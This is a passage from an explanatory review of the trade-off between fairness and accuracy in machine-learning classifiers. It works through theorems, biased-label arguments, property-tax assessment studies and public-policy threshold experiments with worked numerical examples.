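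*FACT* computes the frontiers between fairness and accuracy for two artificial datasets, one where the sensitive attribute is assigned at random and one where it is determined by one of the two features. Fairness criteria reduced accuracy less in the random dataset, and the difference was clearest for demographic parity. How much a criterion reduces accuracy in a real setting, such as bail decisions, has to be measured from the data.

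Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to use a weaker fairness requirement. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the trade-off as a conflict between demographic parity, which requires that a model's decisions not vary with sex at all, and accuracy, which improves when the model uses any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that sex produces. They propose using a causal model to block only the routes from sex to the outcome that people consider unfair, and to keep the others, such as a disease risk that really differs between women and men. This will usually rule out fewer classifiers, so it should reduce accuracy less. It doesn't refute the basic argument, because it changes the fairness requirement. Binkyte and colleagues also want to judge models by how well they would predict after hypothetical changes to the data, which changes the measure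 of accuracy too.

### When equal opportunity rules out prediction

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity without losing any accuracy, but real records rarely allow perfect prediction. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove that, for some data, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant rule, which gives everybody the same answer. They call this level of accuracy trivial. Earlier work had shown that equal opportunity could have this effect in combination with differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on the result, but Pinzón and colleagues show that equal opportunity can have it alone.

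Their example has four types of people. In a lender's terms, it could look like this:

| | Share of applicants | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a short credit history | 37.5% | 45% |
| Women with a long credit history | 12.5% | 75% |
| Men with a short credit history | 25% | 75% |
| Men with a long credit history | 25% | 80% |

The most accurate rule refuses women with a short history and approves everyone else, and it is right 68.75% of the time. But it approves all the men who would repay and only 36% of the women who would. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender has to approve more women or fewer men. Refusing men greatly reduces accuracy, because at least three quarters of them repay. Approving women with a short history reduces it only slightly, because nearly half of them repay. Approving more people of both sexes therefore gains more correct decisions than it loses,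 until the lender has approved everyone. The lender is then right 65% of the time, and no rule that satisfies equal opportunity does better, even one that decides some cases at random.

The lender loses only 3.75 points of accuracy, but its records are now useless to it because they never added much more than that. For almost any set of possible features, Pinzón and colleagues can construct data on which equal opportunity has this effect, but their general theorem doesn't show how common such data are. They also give a condition under which equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy are compatible.

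### Than's three theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, makes the broader claim that unfairness would remain even with unbiased data and well-trained models. Than measures fairness by a ratio, ε, which is the average error outside a group divided by the average error within it. A ratio of 1 means the two errors are equal. Than prefers this ratio to the difference between error rates because a one-point difference matters little between 51% and 50% but a lot between 2% and 1%.

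The theorem about tasks assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors on the group. If m is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve there, then

overall error ≥ ε × m, if ε is 1 or less

When ε is above 1, the right-hand side is smaller by a factor equal to the share of people outside the group. The proof is short. The overall error is a weighted average of the group's error and ε times that error, so it is at least the smaller of the two, and the group's error is at least m.

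Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants and nobody could predict its repayments with less than 30% error, while the lowest possible error for everyone else is 5%. The lowest possible overall error is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. The small group's error can't fall below 30%, so the lender can equalise the two groups' error rates only by making more mistakes about everyone else.

| Error for the small group | Error for everyone else | Ratio | Overall error | Than's lower bound |
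|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.17 | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 18% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Equal error rates triple the overall error. The bound is exact at equality and too low elsewhere.

The theorem requires the classifier to be able to recognise the group from its inputs. Otherwise, another rule could give the group fewer errors than the rule with the lowest overall error does, while giving everyone else more. Than also suggests that the theorem covers more criteria than it does. Than treats demographic parity as a special case in which each approval counts as an error. But a lender can avoid all such "errors" by refusing everyone, so the best rule has none and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to false positive rates alone, since refusing everyone produces no false positives, or to false negative rates alone, since approving everyone produces no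 false negatives.

The theorem doesn't support Than's further claim that, when one group is harder to predict than another, nobody can improve results for one without affecting the other. If the lender's error were 40% for the small group and 5% for everyone else, the lender could reduce the small group's error to 30% and leave everyone else's at 5%. The overall error would fall from 12% to 10%, and the ratio would move closer to 1.

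The theorem about learning assumes that a perfect rule exists but the learner must find it from a limited number of records, n. The proof divides the people outside the group into at least 2n equally common types and labels each type by coin flip. The records cover at most half of these types. For the rest, the learner can only guess and will be wrong half the time on average, so its expected error outside the group is at least ¼. The error inside the group can't exceed 100%, so the expected ratio of error outside the group to error inside it is also at least ¼.

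A ratio of at least ¼ is compatible with perfect equality, where the ratio is 1. A learner that flipped a coin for every applicant would have a ratio of 1. The result therefore proves that some data are hard to learn from, not that learning treats groups unequally. Than attributes the disparity to the difficulty of learning about small groups. That is plausible, but the bound of ¼ does not depend on the group's size.

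Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. To keep the ratio from growing without limit as the group's error approaches zero, Than replaces any group error below a floor, c, with c itself. The worst-case overall error is then at least c times a quarter of the share of people outside the group, so if c shrinks slowly as the data grow, the worst-case error can shrink only slowly too. However, in Than's construction the error is at least a quarter of that share regardless of c, even without a fairness requirement. If the group makes up 20% of people, the overall error is at least 20% for any number of records. The slow learning comes from choosing the hardest possible data for each sample size, not from requiring fairness.

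The theorem about models has the same inequality as the one about tasks, but m now stands for the lowest error on the group that any model in the lender's chosen family can reach. A lender that uses only very simple models might get no lower than 30% error on the small group, when a more flexible model could reach 15%. The limit holds as long as the lender keeps to that family. Than advises looking for better features, more data on the group or a richer class of models, because adjusting thresholds can't take the error below m.

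### Levelling down

Nobody in the small group is better off in the last row of the table than in the first. The lender has reached equality by making more wrong decisions about everybody else, which could be done by reversing about 28% of those decisions at random. This is levelling down, and the result would get a perfect score on a fairness measure based only on the gap between groups.

In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that many methods in fair machine learning achieve equality by making predictions worse for the better-served group, and sometimes for every group. In medicine, for example, this can mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other. They also argued that researchers had adopted a strict form of egalitarianism by default, without defending it. They proposed "levelling up" instead, which means setting a minimum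 standard of performance that a system has to reach for every group.

A minimum standard would change what the lender has to do. If the standard were an error rate of at most 35%, the most accurate rule would already meet it. If it were 25%, no rule based on the present records would meet it, and making mistakes about other people wouldn't help. The lender would then have to collect better information about the small group or stop using the classifier for it.

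The criticism applies less well to demographic parity. When the lender with base rates of 60% and 30% approves 45% of each sex, some men get loans they would otherwise have been refused. Those loans may do them little good, since they are going to default. But where a positive decision is itself a benefit, such as a place on a training course, one group gains what the other loses. Equal error rates can also help the worse-served group if places are limited, because every good candidate an employer wrongly rejects leaves a job open for somebody else.

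### When the frontier includes models that are worse for both groups

Whether levelling down can ever be the best available way to narrow a gap depends on the classifier's inputs. Liang and colleagues' frontier excludes a classifier only if another has lower error for both groups and a smaller gap between them. It suits decision-makers with very different aims, from those who care only about the total number of errors to those who care only about the gap.

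Inputs are "group-balanced" if the classifier that is best for each group has a lower error for that group than for the other. A lender with balanced inputs can therefore give either group the lower error. The frontier then contains only classifiers where one group's error can't fall unless the other's rises, so fairness can't justify a change that raises both groups' errors. Inputs are "group-skewed" if one group has the lower error even under the classifier that is best for the other. Only skewed inputs add a section to the frontier where both groups' errors rise as the gap between them narrows.

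In a version of the 20% example with skewed inputs, the lender doesn't know who belongs to the small group and has only a good or bad credit report on each applicant. Good and bad reports are equally common in both groups. Whether good or bad, a report correctly indicates repayment 70% of the time in the small group and 95% of the time for everyone else. Always following the report minimizes errors in both groups, at 30% and 5%. The lender can narrow the gap only by sometimes ignoring the report, which adds errors in both groups but adds them faster in the group with the more accurate reports. The two rates become equal only at 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. All these classifiers, from the one that always follows the report to the one that always ignores it, are on the frontier.

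If the lender knows each applicant's group, it can do better. Liang and colleagues prove that the frontier is then a line along which the worse-off group always has its lowest possible error. In the example, this line runs through the three rows of the earlier table, with the small group's error fixed at 30% and everyone else's rising from 5% to 30%. Making the errors equal still doesn't help the small group, but it no longer harms them.

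Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who can restrict a classifier's inputs but leaves its design to a lender interested only in accuracy. If the lender may use group identity, banning any other useful input makes every such regulator worse off, whatever balance they want between accuracy and fairness. Banning group identity makes them all worse off only if the remaining inputs are group-balanced. In university admissions, a ban on test scores is therefore hard to justify where admissions officers may consider group identity, but can make sense where they may not.

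### What the theorems leave open

The theorems set limits on the best possible classifiers, but they don't tell a lender whether its own classifier is that good. The lender in the first section has base rates of 80% and 40% and is wrong about 25% of each sex. Under demographic parity, Zhao and Gordon's bound requires the error rates for the two sexes to add up to at least 40 points, and this lender's add up to 50. The bound would allow it to close its approval gap and raise its accuracy from 75% to 80%. Its records may not be good enough for that, but a model below the frontier has room to improve in both accuracy and fairness.

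The theorems also measure accuracy against the recorded label. Žliobaitė explicitly assumes that the labels are objectively correct, as they might be if they show whether a loan was repaid. A label that records whether a manager promoted someone is less trustworthy. In the earlier example of a perfect predictor with base rates of 60% and 30%, suppose the label is promotion instead of repayment, and that 60% of the men deserved promotion but managers passed over half of them. A classifier that correctly picked out the deserving 60% of each sex would satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the records, it would be 85% accurate, which is the theorem's limit, and all of its apparent errors would be the managers' mistakes.

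## The view that biased labels create the apparent cost

In the promotion example, a fair classifier looked less accurate than it was because the labels recorded managers' mistakes. Some researchers think that much of the apparent loss of accuracy from making classifiers fair comes from treating biased labels as the truth.

### Accuracy on the record and in fact

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an employer, and 500 of each are qualified. The employer's records wrongly list 200 of the qualified women as unqualified. One model selects exactly the people who are qualified, and another selects exactly the people the records list as qualified.

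| | Model that follows the facts | Model that follows the records |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 50% | 30% |
| Men selected | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy against the records | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy in fact | 100% | 90% |

Because the real base rates are equal, equal selection rates don't lower real accuracy, though an evaluator who has only the records would conclude that they lower it by 10 points. Each time a model selects one more of the 200 women, its measured accuracy falls by 0.05 points and its real accuracy rises by the same amount.

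Fairness scores that use the biased labels are also wrong. The model that follows the records selects all of the qualified men and only 60% of the qualified women, yet it appears to satisfy equalized odds perfectly because it makes no recorded errors. The model that follows the facts appears to have a false positive rate of 29% for women and zero for men, because it selects 200 of the 700 women whom the records list as unqualified. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so its score is correct for both models.

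Faulty labels also put predictions in the wrong row of the fairness confusion matrix. If the model that matches the facts selects one of the 200 women and would also select her male counterpart, the evaluator will count a true fair prediction as false fair. If the other model rejects her and would select the counterpart, the evaluator will count a false biased prediction as true biased. The columns stay right because the counterpart test compares predictions with one another. Siamese training can also spread the mistake. When a qualified woman is labeled unqualified, it creates an equally qualified male counterpart with the same wrong label.

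### Real traits and observed data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, introduced widely used terms for this gap. The "construct space" contains the traits that a decision-maker cares about, and the "observed space" contains the available data. For example, a college might want applicants with grit but can see only their scores on a survey meant to measure it. The distinction applies to labels as well as features. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) contrasts the grade a student received with the one the student would have received without discrimination.

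Nobody can observe the construct space, so people have to make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two. "What you see is what you get" means that the data closely match the real traits. "We're all equal" means that groups have similar abilities, so large differences in the data must come from somewhere else. They argue that a decision-maker can guarantee similar treatment for people with similar real traits only under the first assumption, while methods that equalise results between groups rely on the second. In the employer's case, one assumption implies that 300 women are qualified and the other that 500 are, and the records are compatible with both.

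Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object to basing an argument on a space that nobody can know. They also doubt that decision-makers always want to predict something abstract. A bank may want to predict default, not "creditworthiness". They argue that if groups differ in the population, a representative sample will reflect the difference, and making results more equal will reduce accuracy. When a fairness rule raises accuracy in such a population, they call the gain happenstance and attribute it to a badly unrepresentative sample.

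Their objection is strong where the label is what the decision-maker cares about, as default may be for a bank. It doesn't address the employer's case, where the records cover every applicant, and so are perfectly representative, but are still wrong about 200 women. Poe and El Mestari are right, though, that a fairness rule contains no information about whether the labels are wrong. Equal selection rates help the employer only because equal numbers of women and men really are qualified.

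### Labels as stand-ins

Cofone thinks the gap is unavoidable because every variable a model predicts is a proxy for what the decision-maker wants. An employer wants good employees but has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, so it may predict similarity to the people it hired before. Other decision-makers use emails per day as a measure of productivity or steps walked as a measure of health. Designers may also have to choose between a large set of loosely relevant labels, such as everyone the company has hired, and a small set of closely relevant ones, such as people hired for the same job.

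According to Cofone, fairness necessarily reduces real accuracy only if the definition of fairness doesn't include accuracy, the label closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about, and the label isn't biased. The condition about close tracking is doubtful, because random mistakes in the labels don't make a fairer model look worse than it is. Suppose every label has the same chance f of being wrong, whoever the person is and whatever the model predicts. A model with a real error rate of e will then have a measured error rate of

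e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = f + (1 − 2f)e

As long as f is below one half, the model with fewer real errors also has fewer measured errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, for example, models that are really 90% and 85% accurate will score 82% and 78%. The difference shrinks but the ranking stays the same, so a fairness rule that lowers measured accuracy also lowers real accuracy. The ranking can reverse only if the labeling errors follow a pattern, such as falling mostly on qualified women.

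Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, list four assumptions that they think researchers on the trade-off leave unexamined:

1. Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.
2. Mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
3. Researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without regard to history.
4. Collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable way to soften the trade-off.

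The third assumption concerns labels. Cooper and Abrams point out that "accuracy" usually means alignment with labels, and that American lenders used to refuse qualified Black applicants and mark them as likely defaulters. A model that learns from such data will repeat the mistake, and the mistake will count as accurate. They conclude that researchers who trade fairness against accuracy are really trading fairness against past unfairness, which they call tautological. This conclusion goes too far when most labels are right. In the employer's records, 1,800 of the 2,000 labels are correct, and a model that ignored them would do much worse than one that followed them.

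Poe and El Mestari reply that describing fairness and accuracy as competing goals can't cause the differences between groups. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the first assumption, but it doesn't address the complaint about labels. Cooper and Abrams advise researchers to state their moral assumptions, then vary them and check whether the conclusions still hold.

### Experiments with injected bias

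In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticize researchers for acknowledging label bias when they design fair models but ignoring it when they measure accuracy. Real datasets rarely include both biased and unbiased labels, so Wick et al. simulate both. Their simulator gives each person an unbiased label that doesn't depend on the sensitive attribute, then produces a biased label from it. A parameter controls how often the bias occurs.

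In one experiment on simulated COMPAS data, Wick and colleagues trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

They also studied selection bias, where the people in the training data are an unrepresentative subset. They tried a method that uses a second, unlabelled set of people. It penalizes the model for wrong predictions, as usual, and also for the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities in that set. In their simulations, this method could overcome both kinds of bias, while other fairness methods overcame only label bias.

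The simulator assumes that "we're all equal", which makes the result less surprising. If both groups have the same true rate of positive labels but a model predicts different rates, some of its predictions for at least one group must be wrong. Wick and colleagues reply that the assumption doesn't guarantee the result, because a model that guesses at random is also fair. They accept that fairness could reduce accuracy where groups really differ, and leave practitioners to decide which assumption fits. In its published summary of the reviews, NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, praised the ideas but found the experiments weak. One reviewer objected that all the data were synthetic and that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

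### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness rule can lead a learner trained only on biased data to the most accurate classifier. Suppose the employer's records now list 300 of the 500 qualified women as unqualified. These mistakes are random, so nothing in the applications distinguishes the 300 from the other 200. The learner can still identify strong applications, but among the women who submitted them, 300 are listed as unqualified and only 200 as qualified.

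The rule that best fits the records therefore selects the qualified men and refuses every woman. It is 90% accurate against the records and 75% accurate in fact. This rule violates equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 100% for men and zero for women. If the learner still refused all women, it would have to refuse all men too, and would be wrong about 500 men whose labels are correct. Its best option is to select everyone with a strong application, which is 85% accurate against the records and 100% accurate in fact.

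The correct rule passes the equal opportunity test on the biased data because the mistakes are random. The women the records still list as qualified are typical of all qualified women, so the rule selects the same share of them as of all qualified women.

In Blum and Stangl's general model, the disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of η. Qualified members of the disadvantaged group stay in the data with probability β₊ and unqualified ones with probability β₋. Each qualified member who stays then has a probability ν of getting the wrong label. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

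(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the top line fails, the learner does better on the biased data by refusing everyone, and if the bottom line fails, it does better by approving everyone. Both lines hold for any amount of bias short of total if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time. A large advantaged group helps because its labels are reliable, so a classifier that treats everyone badly makes many errors on them.

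Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, that its errors are random, and that the learner has unlimited data. Together these assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and to any data distribution if the best available classifier is fair and sufficiently robust. Their results still require the best classifier to be fair on the true data.

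The randomness of the mistakes matters just as much. In the opening example, the model that follows the records can pick out the 200 women the employer misjudged, perhaps because managers marked down women who had taken career breaks. It selects exactly the people the records list as qualified, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the records and is 100% accurate against them. A learner that checked equal opportunity on the records would not reject this model.

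Other corrections depend even more on the type of bias:

- **Equalized odds** works when qualified women are missing from the data but not when they have the wrong labels. The correct rule then appears to make false positives among women, so the test rejects it.
- **Demographic parity** fails when qualified women are missing. If half of them are, the data contain 250 qualified and 500 unqualified women. The correct rule selects a third of these women and half of the men. Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for wrong labels too, but that is too sweeping. In the example with 300 wrong labels, it leads to the correct rule, since nobody is missing and the rule selects half of each sex. Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which it works.
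- **Reweighting** gives qualified women extra weight until they are as common in the data as qualified men. It works for missing people or wrong labels alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose 250 of 1,000 women are qualified, half of these get the wrong label, and two thirds of the unqualified women are missing. The data then list 125 of 500 women as qualified, which is still a quarter, so the method finds nothing to correct.

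An employer who wants to use fairness to repair its data therefore needs to know how the data went wrong.

### Correct labels with worse features

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) often appears alongside these papers, but it assumes that the labels are correct. It attributes the trade-off to features that describe the disadvantaged group less clearly, which makes that group's qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart.

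In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the best pass mark is 2, and 2.3% of qualified people fail. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the best pass mark is 2.5, and 6.7% of qualified people fail. An examiner could achieve equal opportunity by lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2.

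Dutta and colleagues prove that whenever such a change reduces accuracy on the given data, there is some "ideal" distribution on which the fairer rule is the most accurate. In this example, the disadvantaged group's unqualified members also average 0 in that distribution. The figures below are calculated from their distributions, assuming half the group is qualified.

| Pass mark for the disadvantaged group | Qualified people who fail | Accuracy on the given data | Accuracy on the ideal data |
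|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

The theorem gives the recorded-label argument only limited support, because it establishes that a suitable distribution exists, not that the distribution describes anyone's real abilities. Dutta and colleagues also note that the distribution isn't unique. If the labels are correct, the extra mistakes are real. With the lower pass mark, 15.9% of the group's unqualified members pass, up from 6.7%. An ideal exam would have failed them, but that doesn't make them any better at the job.

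Their advice on collecting data is more useful to an examiner. They prove that a new feature makes the two kinds of people easier to separate if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features don't. In the example, adding a modestly informative second measure cuts the disadvantaged group's lowest error rate from 6.7% to about 5.7%. Cooper and Abrams object that collecting more data can mean more surveillance of people who are already watched too much. Dutta and colleagues answer that applicants often want the chance to provide more evidence, as at a job interview, and that decision-makers can collect the extra features from everyone.

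### A world without the effects of race or sex

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann give a causal version of the argument in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025). They imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where sensitive attributes have no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Base rates in that world are equal across groups, so one classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once.

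They transform the data to approximate this world. For example, if a Black applicant has more debt than 30% of Black applicants, the program replaces that figure with the amount that exceeds the debt of 30% of white applicants. Applicants keep their rank within their own group, but the difference in debt between the groups disappears.

They tested the idea on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random approved applicant above a random refused one. As they enforced demographic parity more strongly, AUC fell slightly on the original test data and rose slightly on the transformed data. When they also trained models on transformed data, the gap in positive predictions shrank from about 19 points to 1, and AUC was 0.71 instead of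 0.72.

These results don't establish that the fairer models were better at identifying good borrowers, because the label was whether the lender approved the loan and the data don't include repayment. The transformation also removes the difference between the groups' outcomes from the test data, so a model that predicts equal outcomes should fit that data better. Leininger and colleagues justify the transformation by assuming that discrimination and biased data explain all of the difference between groups. Their simulation, where they knew the outcomes in the fair world, is a better test of whether the method works, but it builds in the same assumption.

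### When correction makes predictions worse

The main difficulty for all these arguments is that unbiased labels are rarely available. The employer's records list 500 men and 300 women as qualified, but no one can tell from those totals how many women the employer misjudged. The table compares a model that follows the records with one that selects 500 of each sex, on the assumption that the second model chooses the most suitable women.

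| Women who are really qualified | Accuracy of following the records | Accuracy of equal selection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 100% |
| 400 | 95% | 95% |
| 300 | 100% | 90% |

Equal selection improves accuracy only if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap. If the gap is mostly real, equal selection adds more mistakes than it removes. Cofone acknowledges in a footnote that a fairness adjustment can correct too little or too much, depending on its size and the size of the bias.

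Equal selection rates don't guarantee the right choice of people, either. Even if 500 women are qualified, a model could reach equal rates by selecting the 300 women recorded as qualified and 200 women who are unqualified. It could also select 300 of each sex and turn away 200 qualified men, which is levelling down. Each of these models is 90% accurate against the records, the same as the model that follows the facts, but only 80% accurate in fact, which is worse than following the records. An evaluator who had only the records and the selection rates could not tell the model that follows the facts from the one that selects unqualified women.

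### Evidence of biased labels

The most direct check is to label some of the cases again. The employer could remove names and other signs of sex from the women's applications and ask new reviewers to judge them. If the reviewers found about 500 qualified women, accuracy alone would justify equal selection. If they found 380, bias would explain 80 of the 200 missing women, and equal selection would be 94% accurate at best, compared with 96% for following the records. The reviewers' judgements of individual women would also help a model learn which ones the employer had misjudged.

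Randomised experiments can reveal bias in the process that produced the labels. Blum and Stangl cite research in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to résumés from a disadvantaged group. These experiments can estimate the average size of the bias, but they don't identify which past decisions were wrong, and one employer's bias may differ from another's.

A decision-maker can also look for an independent measure of the same trait, or find out what happens to people it would normally refuse. A lender could approve a small random sample of them and see how many repay. An employer could do the same with job applicants, but managers who undervalue women when hiring may also undervalue them in performance reviews, so the two measures may agree because they share the same bias.

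None of these checks would detect unequal opportunities earlier in life. If fewer women are qualified because fewer of them got the training, careful reviewers and later performance will both confirm the gap. The labels are then accurate, and better measurement can't settle whether fairness still requires the employer to select equal numbers of women and men.

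## The view that most real models can improve on both

Even with accurate labels, a classifier can be both less accurate and less fair than it could be. The theorems on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy concern the best possible classifiers, and a lender with sparse records or a carelessly chosen model may be far from that limit. Some researchers think this is true of most models in use. If they are right, a fairness-accuracy frontier exists but rarely matters, because the people who run these models can usually improve one property without reducing the other, or improve both.

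A lender can improve both accuracy and fairness in two ways. It can train a better model or set better thresholds with the records it already has, which brings it closer to the frontier for those records. It can also collect new information about applicants, which moves the frontier. The strongest evidence for gains in both accuracy and fairness comes from new information.

### Property tax assessments

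American counties tax homes in proportion to their market value, which an assessor has to estimate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* whether more accurate estimates would also make the tax fairer. This is a regression problem, where the model predicts a number, rather than a classification problem, where it picks a category. Accuracy here means small errors, and fairness means that the tax is proportional to a home's actual market value.

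Suppose one home is worth $100,000 and another $500,000, and the assessor values them at $120,000 and $450,000. The average error is 15%. At a tax rate of 1%, the owner of the cheaper home pays 1.2% of its real value and the owner of the more expensive one pays 0.9%. A tax that takes a larger share of the value of cheaper homes is regressive. One measure of regressivity, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price (here 1.05) divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices (0.95). Here it is 1.11, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

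Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties, and took the sale price as the home's true value. Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties. They argue that the main cause is poor data and simple models. Assessors usually can't see inside a home, so their estimates drift towards the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones.

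That correlation doesn't show what would happen if a particular county improved its model, so the researchers trained two models for each of 2,059 counties. Both used LASSO, a linear method that shrinks or drops unhelpful features. One had three features of each home, such as its floor area and year of construction, and the other had 1 to 12 more. The extra features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

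The three-feature models were weak by design, so a further experiment started from the actual assessments in 1,619 counties, all in states that don't cap annual increases in assessed value. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict sale prices from the current assessment and the date of sale. They then added Census data about the neighbourhood, such as education, income and unemployment, but not race. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of them, and one improved at the expense of the other in the remaining nine.

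These success rates, 99.9% and 96%, exclude counties where the change in either measure was too small to detect. The Census data produced a clear gain on both measures in only 14% of the counties tested. Even so, only 10 of 1,146 clear results in the two experiments were trade-offs. The Census data also lowered average assessments in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents are Black.

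Cook County, Illinois, offers some evidence from practice. It has used a model based on decision trees since 2019, and in that time has cut the tax obligations of owners in the bottom 70% of the price range by more than a billion dollars. Few counties have followed. In a 2019 survey, 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, and the most common reason the others gave for not using them was that they believed their existing methods worked at least as well.

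### More accurate but less fair assessments

Appeals against assessments can raise accuracy and reduce fairness at the same time. Suppose the example includes a third home, worth $500,000 but assessed at $600,000, and the county corrects the assessment to $500,000 after the owner appeals. The average error across the three homes falls from 16.7% to 10%, but the price-related differential rises from 1.03 to 1.06, because the owner of the cheap home still overpays and the owner of the $500,000 home no longer does. In Cook County, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023.

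Smith and colleagues derive a formula for the link between the two properties. Write s for the logarithm of a home's price. They measure fairness by the log coefficient, β, which is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. If β is −0.2, a home worth 1% more gets an assessment only about 0.8% higher. When a county replaces model A with model B, β changes by

β_B − β_A = [(Var_B − Var_A) + (bias_B² − bias_A²) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)] / (2 × Var(s))

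Var_A and Var_B are the variances of the two models' predictions of s, bias is a model's average error, and MSE is its mean squared error. (Smith and colleagues leave out Var(s), which is the same for both models and affects only the scale. Their final formula also swaps the two bias terms, apparently by mistake, since their derivation gives the order shown here.) β rises when squared error falls, but also when the variance of the predictions rises. If both models have zero bias, a more accurate model is less fair when the variance of its predictions falls by more than its squared error does.

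The invented models below have no average bias, and Var(s) is 1.

| Model | Variance of predictions | Mean squared error | Log coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A because its predictions are less erratic, but they are also closer to the average, which makes the tax slightly more regressive. Model C is both more accurate and fairer than Model A because it better distinguishes cheap homes from expensive ones.

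A further step, which is not in the paper, helps to explain why trade-offs were so rare. If a model makes the best possible prediction of s from its data, as judged by squared error, the variance of its predictions equals Var(s) − MSE. The log coefficient is then

β = −MSE / Var(s)

For such a model, any new data that reduce the error must also make the tax less regressive by the same proportion. Real models aren't perfect, and the main results use other measures of accuracy and fairness, so this is only part of the explanation. But it suggests the two scores largely measure the same thing here, since a perfect assessment always gives a proportional tax. The same isn't true of lending and demographic parity, which a perfect predictor of repayment can fail badly.

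Smith and colleagues think their finding could apply to other taxes on wealth, such as inheritance tax, and contrast it with classification problems where researchers have found trade-offs. They tested only two kinds of model and one kind of improvement, adding data. They warn that the results may not hold for an agency that already works near the frontier, or that lacks the data, staff or legal freedom to improve.

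Smith and colleagues also discuss whether sale prices are the right standard. One study they cite found that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. Assessments that perfectly matched prices biased in this way would be accurate only relative to a biased label. Smith and colleagues argue that such assessments would still be fairer than current ones, because they would reduce the tax on homes that are now over-assessed.

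### Choosing whom to help

Better use of existing records can also make a classifier fairer with very little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four tasks in which a programme can help only a limited number of people or places. Three of the tasks came from work with government agencies and the fourth from public data.

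| Task | Selected for help | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose, California | Some of about 4,500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Pupils over the usual age for their grade and others |
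| Advice on classroom funding appeals, DonorsChoose | 1,000 appeals | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

The study measured performance by precision, the share of people selected who had the need or problem, and fairness by equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate for each group. Before any correction, the jail model reached white people in need at a 50% higher rate than non-white people in need, and the disparity in the school model was as high as 250%.

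To close the gaps, the researchers gave each group its own threshold while keeping the total number selected the same. They trained models on older data, set the thresholds on data from a later period, and measured the results on data from a still later one, as an agency would have to do. Disparities shrank substantially, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any task, and none of the changes in precision was statistically significant.

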